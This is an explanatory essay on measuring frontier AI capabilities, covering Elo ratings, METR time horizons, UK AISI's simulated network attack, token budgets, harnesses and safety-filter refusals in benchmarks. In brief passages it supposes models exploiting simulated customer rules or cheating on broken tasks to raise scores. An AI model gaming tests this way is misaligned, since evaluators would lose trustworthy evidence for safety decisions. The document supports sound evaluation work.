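In a contest between models, the tasks get harder whenever the opponents improve. Evaluators usually summarise the results with a rating such as Elo, which comes from chess. If two players have ratings *A* and *B*, the first player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 400 points gives 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. A rating of 1,800 is therefore meaningful only relative to the ratings of other players in the same pool.

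Win rates between competing AIs can mislead safety decisions because they measure only relative skill. Suppose AI attackers and AI defenders compete over a simulated computer network, and each side wins half the time. A year later both have improved by 400 Elo points, and each still wins half the time. But the new attackers would beat the old defenders 91% of the time, and many real networks may still have the old defences. The attackers could have crossed a danger threshold without any change in their contest results. A high rating can also make a harmless attacker seem dangerous, if the other systems in the pool are weak.

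To judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, evaluators need some fixed opponents that resemble real ones, such as a network with the defences that hospitals typically use. Results against these opponents help show what the model could do outside the contest, but they have a ceiling, because an attacker that always wins can't show further improvement. Playing the rest of the pool doesn't fully remove this ceiling, because the strongest model has no stronger opponent. If it wins every game, the results show only that its lead is large.

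Simulated businesses score models in money instead of a rating, and money looks like a more absolute measure. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. In the worst of its five runs, it finished with less than the initial $500. The average hides this loss, and a single run could have made the model look excellent or useless.

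A vending machine can sell only so much in a simulated year, so profits have a limit even if the test's designers don't know what it is. Adding rival businesses makes the task harder but brings back the problem with ratings, because each model's profit then depends on how good its rivals are. If five equally skilled models share a market worth $10,000 in profit, each earns about $2,000, however skilled they are. Simulated customers also follow rules that someone wrote, so a model might earn a high profit by exploiting those rules in ways that would fail with real customers.

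### Choosing between the designs

| Design | What limits the score | Main cost | Checking results | Reuse | Link to a danger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved problems | Number of solvable problems | Computing power, choosing problems | Very reliable in Lean, slow with referees | Once per problem | Weak |
| Optimisation | Physical or statistical optimum | Experiments, human comparison | Easy, but needs repeated timing | Until models learn the improvements | Fairly close for AI research |
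| Generated puzzles | A general method that solves every size | Designing a useful difficulty setting | Easy with a solver | New puzzles at little cost | Usually weak |
| Opponents and businesses | Strength of the field, size of the market | Many repeated games | Easy to score, hard to interpret | Good if old opponents stay available | None without fixed, realistic opponents |

Optimisation tasks are the best starting point for evaluating the danger that AI will speed up its own development, because AI development includes such tasks. But even a large speed-up on one task may make little difference to a company's progress. If a model makes a piece of code run 52 times faster, and that code accounts for 10% of a project's time, the project finishes just under 10% sooner.

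So far, the evidence on this danger has come from sources other than optimisation tasks. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra compared METR's report on the faster progress at Anthropic with the company's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She was judging the pace of the whole company, so evaluators who wanted to draw a similar conclusion from an optimisation task would need to know how much of its work resembles the task and what else limits the company's progress.

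## Scoring finely enough to tell strong models apart

When METR calculates a time horizon, it counts every attempt as a pass or a fail, even on tasks that have a finer score. On one RE-Bench task, which involves training a small chat model, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Claude Opus 4.6 passed every attempt (METR, 2026). From the pass rates alone, we can't tell whether the newer model did far better work or the two models scored just below and just above the pass mark.

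Recording only whether each attempt passes discards information, so evaluators need more attempts to estimate a model's average quality as precisely as they could with full scores. Suppose the quality of the model's work varies along a bell curve. If half the attempts pass, evaluators need about 1.6 times as many. If 95% pass, they need about 4.5 times as many.

Many tasks can only be scored as pass or fail, such as those that require an agent to find a hidden flag. For these tasks, how much evaluators learn from a result depends mostly on how well the task's difficulty matches the model's ability.

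### How much one task reveals about a model

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods that psychologists developed for exams. Its simplest version gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. The chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*))).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. If ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, the chance is 73%, and if it exceeds it by three, 95%.

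A task is informative if a small change in ability would noticeably change the result. The slope of the curve measures that change and equals *p*(1 − *p*), as does the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. Statisticians define a task's information as the slope squared divided by the variance, which is also *p*(1 − *p*).

| Chance of success | Information | Tasks needed to match one with a 50% chance |
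|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |

The information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. If the best model has a 50% chance of passing each of 20 tasks, the standard error of its estimate is 0.45. Adding 100 tasks that it passes 99% of the time makes the suite six times as large but only reduces the error to 0.41. Adding 20 more tasks that it has a 50% chance of passing reduces the error to 0.32.

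Evaluators need to know how difficult each task is for this calculation. Exam boards work this out from the results of thousands of students, some of whom solve even the hardest questions. Evaluators have a few dozen models at most, and if none of them has solved a task, the results can't be used to tell whether models are close to solving it or ten years away. To place such a task on the scale, evaluators need some other measure of difficulty.

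### How METR fits a time horizon

METR uses the time a skilled person needs. Its model is a version of item response theory in which the difficulty of a task is the logarithm of its human time, *t*, and a model's ability is the logarithm of its 50% time horizon, *h*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*))).

The extra number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits the curve separately for each AI model:

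1. The agent attempts each task several times, typically eight.
2. METR gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.
3. A program finds the values of *h* and β that make the observed results most probable.
4. The horizon at any success rate *p* is *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). At 50% this is just *h*, and at 80% it is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

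METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. On this curve, the model would succeed 37% of the time on 30-hour tasks, and its success rate would fall to 20% only on tasks of over 120 hours. No task in METR's suite at the time was longer than 30 hours, so the data covered little of the lower half of the S-curve METR was fitting.

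METR calculates 95% intervals by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task. It refits the curve to the resampled data and repeats the process many times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. According to a January note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026), reproducing the analysis takes about 300,000 fits, mostly for these intervals.

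### Why the interval widens near the top

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its upper end was more than twice the length of the longest task. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, the Planned Obsolescence version of Cotra's essay on her forecasts, gives the results behind this interval. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes, including four reliably.

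That leaves five tasks the model never solved, and the upper bound depends heavily on them. If we draw 19 times at random from the 19 tasks, with repeats allowed, there is about a 9% chance that at most two of the draws are unsolved tasks. The model then appears to succeed at almost everything, and the fitted curve doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task.

In May 2026, METR added an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate was higher than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, but the upper bound was lower. Neither interval rules out that the model can complete a 40-hour week of software work half the time.

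The two intervals overlap almost completely, but the overlap exaggerates how hard it is to compare the models. Both attempted many of the same tasks, so a suite that happens to be easy raises both horizons. METR notes that the uncertainty about the difference between two models is therefore somewhat smaller than their separate intervals suggest. That helps with ranking models, but a safety decision usually depends on a single model's capability.

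Adding long tasks helps narrow the interval. When METR more than doubled the number of tasks of at least eight hours, the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Even if evaluators already knew a model's β, narrowing the interval to a factor of two in each direction would take about 90 independent tasks near its horizon for a β of 0.6, and 32 for a β of 1.

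Running each task more often is a poor substitute for adding tasks. Suppose a model always solves a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. METR found roughly this pattern for GPT-5. Going from one attempt per task to eight shrinks the standard error of the average score by 16%. Doubling the number of tasks instead shrinks it by 29% and needs a quarter as many total attempts.

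Small samples have long affected METR's results. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original suite had just 14 tasks estimated to take one to four hours, the range that included the best models' horizons in 2025. On 14 tasks, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

METR's interval also leaves out some errors. METR tried several other reasonable analyses on Claude Opus 4.6, along with one deliberately artificial test, and all of those in the table below lowered its horizon:

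| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | very roughly 7 to 9 hours |
| Use only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Counting more successes lowers the 50% horizon here because the fitting method heavily penalises failures that the curve predicts are very unlikely. It penalises a failure with a predicted chance of 0.1% ten times as heavily as one with a predicted chance of 50%. A few failures on trivial tasks therefore make the whole curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours.

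Errors in task lengths matter because they can be large. METR estimates that one person's time on a task is within about a factor of three of the task's true length only 80% of the time. For lengths that METR estimated without timing anyone, the factor is four. One person who wrote some of the tasks complains in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR's data lists the easy version of a task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

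METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the public tasks, which would have helped explain the drop on private ones. Anthropic also told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Almost all of the drop came from the RE-Bench tasks, and the model does especially well at optimisation. METR considers the choice of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty and thinks the results of reasonable analyses mostly fall within its intervals. Still, a choice that moves the estimate from 12 hours to seven could decide whether a model falls below a threshold, so evaluators should decide how to analyse the results before they see them.

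### Counting steps in "The Last Ones"

Evaluators can get more information from a long task by giving credit for intermediate steps. UK AISI did this with "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10.

The pass rates alone don't clearly separate the two versions of Mythos Preview. If both were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large 37% of the time. Pass rates are even less useful for weaker models, because a model that always stops at step two and one that always stops at step 30 both score zero. The step count shows the difference, and evaluators can use it as a warning well before the first complete attack.

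How much warning a step count gives depends on how hard the remaining steps are. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model could not recover from a mistake, a model that averaged 16 steps would complete all 32 in about 22% of its attempts. If it did so far less often, the later steps would have to be harder. The number of steps left is therefore a poor guide to how soon models will succeed.

A model can also have a high step count but a low chance of success. Suppose one model completes every step 99% of the time except step 28, where it succeeds only 2% of the time, while a second model completes every step 97% of the time.

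| | Average steps completed | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 23.6 | 1.5% |
| Second model | 20.1 | 38% |

The first model scores higher on step count, but the second is about 25 times as likely to complete the attack. If step 28 is the one that stops most human attackers, the first model has learned almost all of the attack but still can't reliably do the most important step.

Evaluators can avoid this mistake by reporting, for each step, how many attempts reached it and how many got past it. A sharp drop at one step shows where the obstacle is. Evaluators can then start some attempts just before that step, with the necessary passwords and access already in place, and measure the model's success rate there directly. This takes much less compute than running the whole attack until enough attempts reach the step.

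Weighting steps by human time is better than counting them equally, since finding an unknown flaw may take an expert days and copying a file takes seconds. But a step that takes people a long time may still be easy for a model. Milestones are also tied to a particular route. If an agent finds a shorter way into the last computer, a grader that checks only for the expected steps will give the better attack a low score. An agent that reaches the goal by any legitimate route should therefore get full marks.

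### The 2023 argument about smooth metrics

Researchers have disagreed before about whether finer scores make language models' progress easier to predict. They had used the word "emergent" for abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often came from the scoring.

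Suppose three successively larger models get each digit of a ten-digit answer right 50%, 80% and 95% of the time. If the grader accepts only a completely correct answer, they score about 0.1%, 11% and 60%. The scores seem to jump suddenly, although per-digit accuracy rose steadily. Schaeffer et al. found that several apparent jumps became smooth when they gave credit for partly correct answers.

Jason Wei, who led the paper that popularised the idea of emergence, replied that a nearly correct sum is still wrong and that people often care about the exact answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) later reported that performance on some tasks stayed near chance until a model's training loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous metrics.

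Wei's objection is the more important for safety. An attack that fails at the last step may do no harm, so the danger really can arrive suddenly even if the skills behind it improve gradually. But developers still need to see those skills improving. Schaeffer and his co-authors were right that an all-or-nothing score can hide that improvement, although Du and colleagues' results mean that a finer score won't always reveal it.

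Evaluators can also get a smooth trend from pass-or-fail results by using tasks with a wide range of difficulty. METR does this by combining tasks that range from a few seconds to many hours long. A model's success may jump from 0% to 100% on one task while its time horizon grows gradually, because different tasks make that jump at different times.

### Pass or fail against continuous grading

Coefficient Giving wants task grading to be "fine-grained or ideally continuous, rather than binary". Black and colleagues recommend a pass-or-fail main score with more detailed scores alongside it. Both want the detail and neither makes its preference a strict requirement, so they disagree mostly about which kind of score should come first. Coefficient Giving also lists an open question, which it credits UK AISI with raising, about how best to grade long, complex tasks continuously.

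A complete success is much stronger evidence of a dangerous capability than a high average score. A model that completes the whole attack even once under realistic conditions is capable of it. An average of 90% might mean that the model finishes nine attacks in ten, or that it gets 90% of the way through every attack and never succeeds. Black and colleagues' order is therefore better for showing that a model has a dangerous capability.

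Continuous grading is most valuable for ruling a capability out, which is harder with pass or fail alone. A model that fails ten out of ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Evaluators have a much better argument that success is unlikely if they also know that every attempt ended at step three of 32, for reasons the model showed no sign of overcoming. If several attempts reached step 31, they should worry even though the pass rate is the same.

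Finer scoring can also make a decision easier to manipulate, even unintentionally. A company that combines 32 steps, three quality ratings and a time bonus into one number can weight them in many ways. If it picks the weights after seeing the results, it can probably find some that put the model on the side of the threshold it prefers. A single pass mark is harder to manipulate this way, provided that the company sets it in advance and can explain why work just below it would be much less dangerous.

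Sometimes a continuous scale has a natural pass mark. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* grades laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments) on a 10-point scale, where a score below five means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component and wouldn't work. The difference between four and five therefore has a practical meaning that the difference between seven and eight may not have.

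For a threshold decision, it is best to make complete success the main result and use the finer scores to trigger earlier action. With "The Last Ones", a developer could commit to treating any complete attack as evidence that the capability is present. It could also commit to building harder tests and preparing safeguards as soon as any attempt gets past the step that experts consider the main obstacle. The average step count would be a poor trigger because a model can raise it by getting better at the easy steps.

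### Reliability as a second scale

Evaluators can also gain headroom by requiring more consistent success instead of longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite, the longest of any model at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, when the 50% measurement had mostly saturated, the best public models still had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. METR's suite has many more tasks around that length, so it can measure the 80% horizon with less extrapolation.

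This extra headroom is partly an illusion. METR fits one curve with two adjustable numbers, so results on any task affect both horizons. A model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its curve becomes shallower. METR recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one. *My picture of the present in AI* adds that the 80% figure increasingly depends on niche tasks with little relevance to automating software or AI research.

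Another criticism is that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches this figure by reanalysing the data with a statistical model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. It argues that METR's curve describes success on a task of typical difficulty, which can be higher than the average across all tasks of that length. For example, if an AI model succeeds 99% of the time on half of all one-hour tasks and 61% on the other half, its average is 80%, but it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task of middling difficulty.

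The distinction is real, but METR's own checks are evidence against a tenfold error. METR tried several other methods, including a simple rolling average of success rates, which counts easy and hard tasks together and assumes no particular curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives raised the 80% horizon by up to a factor of two. Correcting for errors in task lengths also tended to raise it.

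Higher reliability is much harder to measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length. A simple calculation gives the same number. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row, so a perfect run is just enough to show that its failure rate is probably below 1%. The tasks must also be almost free of faults. If 2% are broken, no model can score above 98% without cheating, and every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero. Research that METR cites found that even people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks.

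How much reliability matters depends on the danger. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, while a company that wants to leave an AI system running its research needs it to succeed nearly every time. METR notes that some work isn't worth automating below a success rate of 98%. The results from "The Last Ones" give very different impressions on these two standards, if we treat attempts as independent:

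| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 | Five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 97% | 0.2% |
| 60% (later version) | 99.99% | 8% |

The earlier version was already nearly as dangerous as the later one in the hands of a persistent attacker, although in a real network a failed attempt might alert the defenders. The later version was a large improvement for someone who needs dependable results, but it still wasn't good enough.

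These formulas work for repeated attempts at one task, but they fail for an average over many. Take the model that always solves a third of its tasks, never solves a third and solves the rest half the time. Its average is 50%, so the formula predicts that it would solve 99.6% of the tasks at least once in eight tries. It would actually solve about 67%. The formula also predicts that it would solve only 0.4% of them eight times out of eight, when the true figure is about 33%. Evaluators should therefore publish the results for each task, so that others can calculate whichever measure suits the threat. (How many tries a model gets is also a question of budget.)

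### When a model does the grading

Continuous grading is easy when the score is a running time, but someone has to judge the quality of a plan or a piece of research. Experts are slow and expensive, so evaluators often ask another AI model to grade instead. Black and colleagues advise against using a model for anything except checking whether an answer matches the official one. They discourage numerical ratings because of known problems with accuracy and bias.

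Their standard also requires fully automatic scoring. Together, these two rules make it hard to include tasks whose results need judgement. Naam argues that mechanical pass-or-fail scoring biases AI benchmarks towards clear-cut work, and a suite that followed both rules would be open to that criticism. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and METR's researchers scored some of the results themselves.

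Even small grading errors make strong models harder to tell apart. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of good work and wrongly passes 5% of bad work, two models that really succeed 90% and 98% of the time will score 86% and about 93%. A perfect model would score 95%, and one with no ability would score 5%. False passes matter when testing for a rare and dangerous capability, because a handful of them could look like the first signs of it.

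Consistent biases are worse, since averaging over more tasks doesn't remove them. If a grader gives long answers higher marks, a new model that writes more will appear to have improved. A grader can also fail to recognise work that is better than its own. It may give two seemingly excellent research plans the same mark because it misses the reason one of them would fail. The grader, rather than the tasks, then sets the test's ceiling. Newsroom America reports that AI models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests, so this is a practical concern for open-ended work.

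UK AISI's biology tests use two methods to make model grading more trustworthy. Two models grade each protocol on the 10-point scale, and the institute has tested some of the protocols in a laboratory. Using two graders reduces random errors, but both may make the same systematic mistakes, so the laboratory work is the more important check. Where experiments aren't possible, experts should grade a sample without seeing the model's marks. The sample should include plenty of work from the strongest models, because a grader that matches experts on mediocre work may still be unable to rank the best.

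## Giving the model enough compute and the right tools

A low score shows headroom only if the model had a fair chance to do better. A suite looks harder than it is if evaluators stop the model while it is still making progress, run it in a harness that loses the model's notes, or set tasks that its safety filters block. A developer may then rule out a capability that someone with a bigger budget or better software could get from the same model.

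### How scores change with the token budget

Evaluators cap the number of tokens an agent may use because long runs cost money. Until recently the cap made little difference, because most agents lost track of their work or got stuck long before the tokens ran out. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, this began to change for cybersecurity with the models released from November 2025. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, gave models much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's own runs. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens, so a cap of 10 million would have made those tasks look too hard for them.

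Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI illustrates this with a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If that trend continued, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the same effect in other subjects. They ran six models on five public benchmarks and added the institute's earlier results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack. Across all seven benchmarks, the study covers 12 models. Each model made five attempts at every task under each set of conditions, with help of three kinds:

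- It could use 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the public benchmarks, 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and up to 100 million on "The Last Ones".
- When its record of the work got too long, it replaced the older part with a summary, a technique called compaction.
- On the public benchmarks it could submit up to 999 answers, though an attempt ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

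The table shows the gain in average score on the public benchmarks over what models scored at budgets typical of published evaluations. Where those budgets vary, the gain is relative to the score at the largest.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
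| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the researchers used only 12 problems. Each problem counts for 8.3 points, so the average gain is equivalent to solving fewer than two more problems.

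UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a much larger gain for software, about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro between 1 and 10 million tokens. The two results are compatible because the published evaluations with the largest token budgets already cover most of that range. Evaluators who stop below a million tokens miss most of the gain.

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. This plateau doesn't prove they had reached the limit of their medical ability. McFadyen and colleagues note that the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, but that the harness or the grading model could also have held the scores down.

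Readers of a published score often can't check whether the budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources for these benchmarks, and 42 of them gave no token limit.

### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

Longer tasks need more tokens. UK AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The relationship roughly follows a power law,

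tokens needed = *c* × *t*^α,

where *t* is the human time, *c* is a constant and α is between about 0.7 and 1. If α is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If α is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

"The Last Ones" takes an expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If we use that one task to set *c*, we can estimate the smallest budget that would give a model any chance on tasks of other lengths:

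| Human time | Tokens needed if α = 0.7 | Tokens needed if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.7 million | 1.5 million |
| 8 hours | 16 million | 12 million |
| 40 hours | 49 million | 60 million |
| 320 hours | 210 million | 480 million |

A cap of 10 million tokens would give a model enough compute for a full attempt at the one-hour tasks, but too little to have a real chance at the eight-hour ones. Its success rate would fall steeply with task length, just as it would if the model weren't capable of longer work. If evaluators added harder tasks without raising the cap, the evaluation would appear to have more headroom than it really did.

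Individual tasks differ a lot from this trend, so the table is only a rough guide. It may also underestimate the tokens that long tasks need, because the data leaves out tasks that no agent solved within the cap, and the tasks that need the most tokens are the most likely to be missing.

When UK AISI raised the token budget on its narrow cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the 80% time horizon of the best current models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, or about 2.8 doublings. The institute had earlier estimated that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, so changing the budget moved the result by as much as 13 months of progress.

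An error of this size could ruin a plan for replacing a suite. If the suite's longest tasks take 32 hours, models improving at the institute's rate would take about 19 months to reach that length from a 2-hour horizon, but less than six months from a 14-hour horizon.

Even the 4.7-month doubling time depends on the budget, because the institute measured it with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper. If it were that much steeper over the whole period, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months and the larger budget would be equivalent to eight months of progress instead of 13.

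The trend is steeper because newer models make better use of extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models improved mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more consistently, and less often by using fewer tokens. A low token cap therefore hides more of a new model's ability than an old one's. Two models that tie at 2.5 million tokens may score very differently at 50 million, so evaluators should repeat the comparison with a larger budget before concluding that progress has stalled.

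### Extra attempts and feedback

Evaluators can use a larger token budget for one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, splitting it made little difference on average, and three of the newer models did worse because each attempt had only a tenth of the tokens. Evaluators who try only one arrangement may miss part of what a model can do.

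Feedback also affects scores. In half of their runs on the public benchmarks, the researchers told the model whether each submission was right. On HealthBench, they gave it a partial score instead. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing multiple submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it.

Whether to give the model feedback depends on what the evaluation is for. A person who uses a model to attack a computer can see whether the attack worked, so feedback is realistic. Someone who asks a difficult biology question usually has no answer key, so a score achieved with feedback from one would overstate how much the model could help.

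Even when models received no feedback, the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any submission was right. A model can submit the right answer and then replace it with a wrong one, and a user wouldn't know which to trust. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. Evaluators should count the final answer to measure how useful a model is, but can count any correct answer to get an upper bound.

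### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

More tokens don't help much if the harness keeps discarding what the model has learned. OpenAI noticed this when its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also removed the oldest moves.

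OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old moves. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but these are general settings it already used in its products, not strategies written for the games.

The organisation behind the benchmark then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways and published the results on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls its own software the Standard harness and the version with OpenAI's memory features the Provider Adapter. It ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which are shown here:

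| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores without and with the adapter, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, but this barely affects the comparison because the model scored at least 96.7% with the adapter at every level. It did better with a good memory and no reasoning effort than with a poor memory and maximum effort. The adapter runs also cost less at every level.

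The Standard harness compares models using the same minimal software, with each model deciding for itself what to write down. The Provider Adapter measures what one model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores. The standard score is fairer for ranking models from different companies, but the adapter score is the right one for safety decisions, because customers and attackers can choose the better software. The benchmark still appears to have considerable headroom for GPT-6 Astra on the standard score, but the adapter score shows that it has almost none.

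Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That is still a very large improvement, but some of the apparent rise to 99.9% came from software that Sol hadn't used.

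### Refusals and GDPx

A model can also fail because it refuses the task or a safety filter stops it. This especially affects safety evaluations, since the tasks that matter most are the ones that filters are meant to block.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, shows how hard the resulting scores can be to interpret. Its tasks cover 11 commercially valuable fields, including chip design, law, biology and cybersecurity. The best model scored only 12% when the benchmark came out on 2 November, which suggests a great deal of headroom. Models had up to eight hours per task and ran in their own developers' harnesses where possible, so weak software is a less likely explanation for the low score than it was for ARC-AGI-3.

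Safety filters account for some of the missing points, though nobody outside SemiAnalysis can easily tell how many. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that, according to SemiAnalysis, the filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12% and GPT-6 Astra came third with 9.6%, but Astra came first when those three fields were excluded. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best biology score, which SemiAnalysis attributed to looser filters.

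The change in ranking could be due to stricter filters on Astra or to its weaker ability in the three excluded fields. Each field counts equally, so for Astra to overtake Claude Opus 5.5 once those fields were excluded, it must have trailed by more than 26 points in total across them, or about 9 points per field on average. To separate the two explanations, evaluators need to know how many attempts ended in a refusal.

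The ranking has since changed. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on 26 November.

Refusals are often easy to spot in logs. Notebookcheck describes a test that gave each model ten tries at attacking a deliberately insecure app. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused immediately in nearly every run and used a median of 9,000 tokens, while every other model used over 100,000. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the task twice and got close several more times before its safeguards ended the session. These late stops are harder to notice because the log shows a long, competent attempt that ends without a result.

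Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 end in refusals and 15 succeed. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of 15%. Leaving them out gives 25%, but the remaining attempts may be on easier or less dangerous tasks. If every refused attempt would have succeeded, the score would have been 55%. Without more information, evaluators can say only that the model's ability is between 15% and 55%, a range too wide to rule out much.

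Developers can narrow the gap between a model's score and what it can do by testing a version without filters or refusal training. Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to do the same. The score with safeguards on still helps evaluators judge how well those safeguards work, but it isn't an upper bound on what the model can do, because someone may find a way around them.

### How to find a large enough budget

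Evaluators don't need a separate set of runs for each budget. If they let every attempt continue to the highest cap and record how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded, they can calculate the success rate at any smaller budget from the same data. The procedure is:

1. Try a few tasks first and read the logs. Fix any harness that forgets earlier work, and find out whether the model refuses.
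2. Run every task several times with the largest affordable budget.
3. Plot the success rate against the number of tokens, with each equal step along the horizontal axis representing a doubling.
4. Check whether the curve has flattened. If it hasn't, raise the cap and continue.
5. If the money runs out while the curve is still rising, report the result as a lower bound, such as "at least 40% with 50 million tokens".

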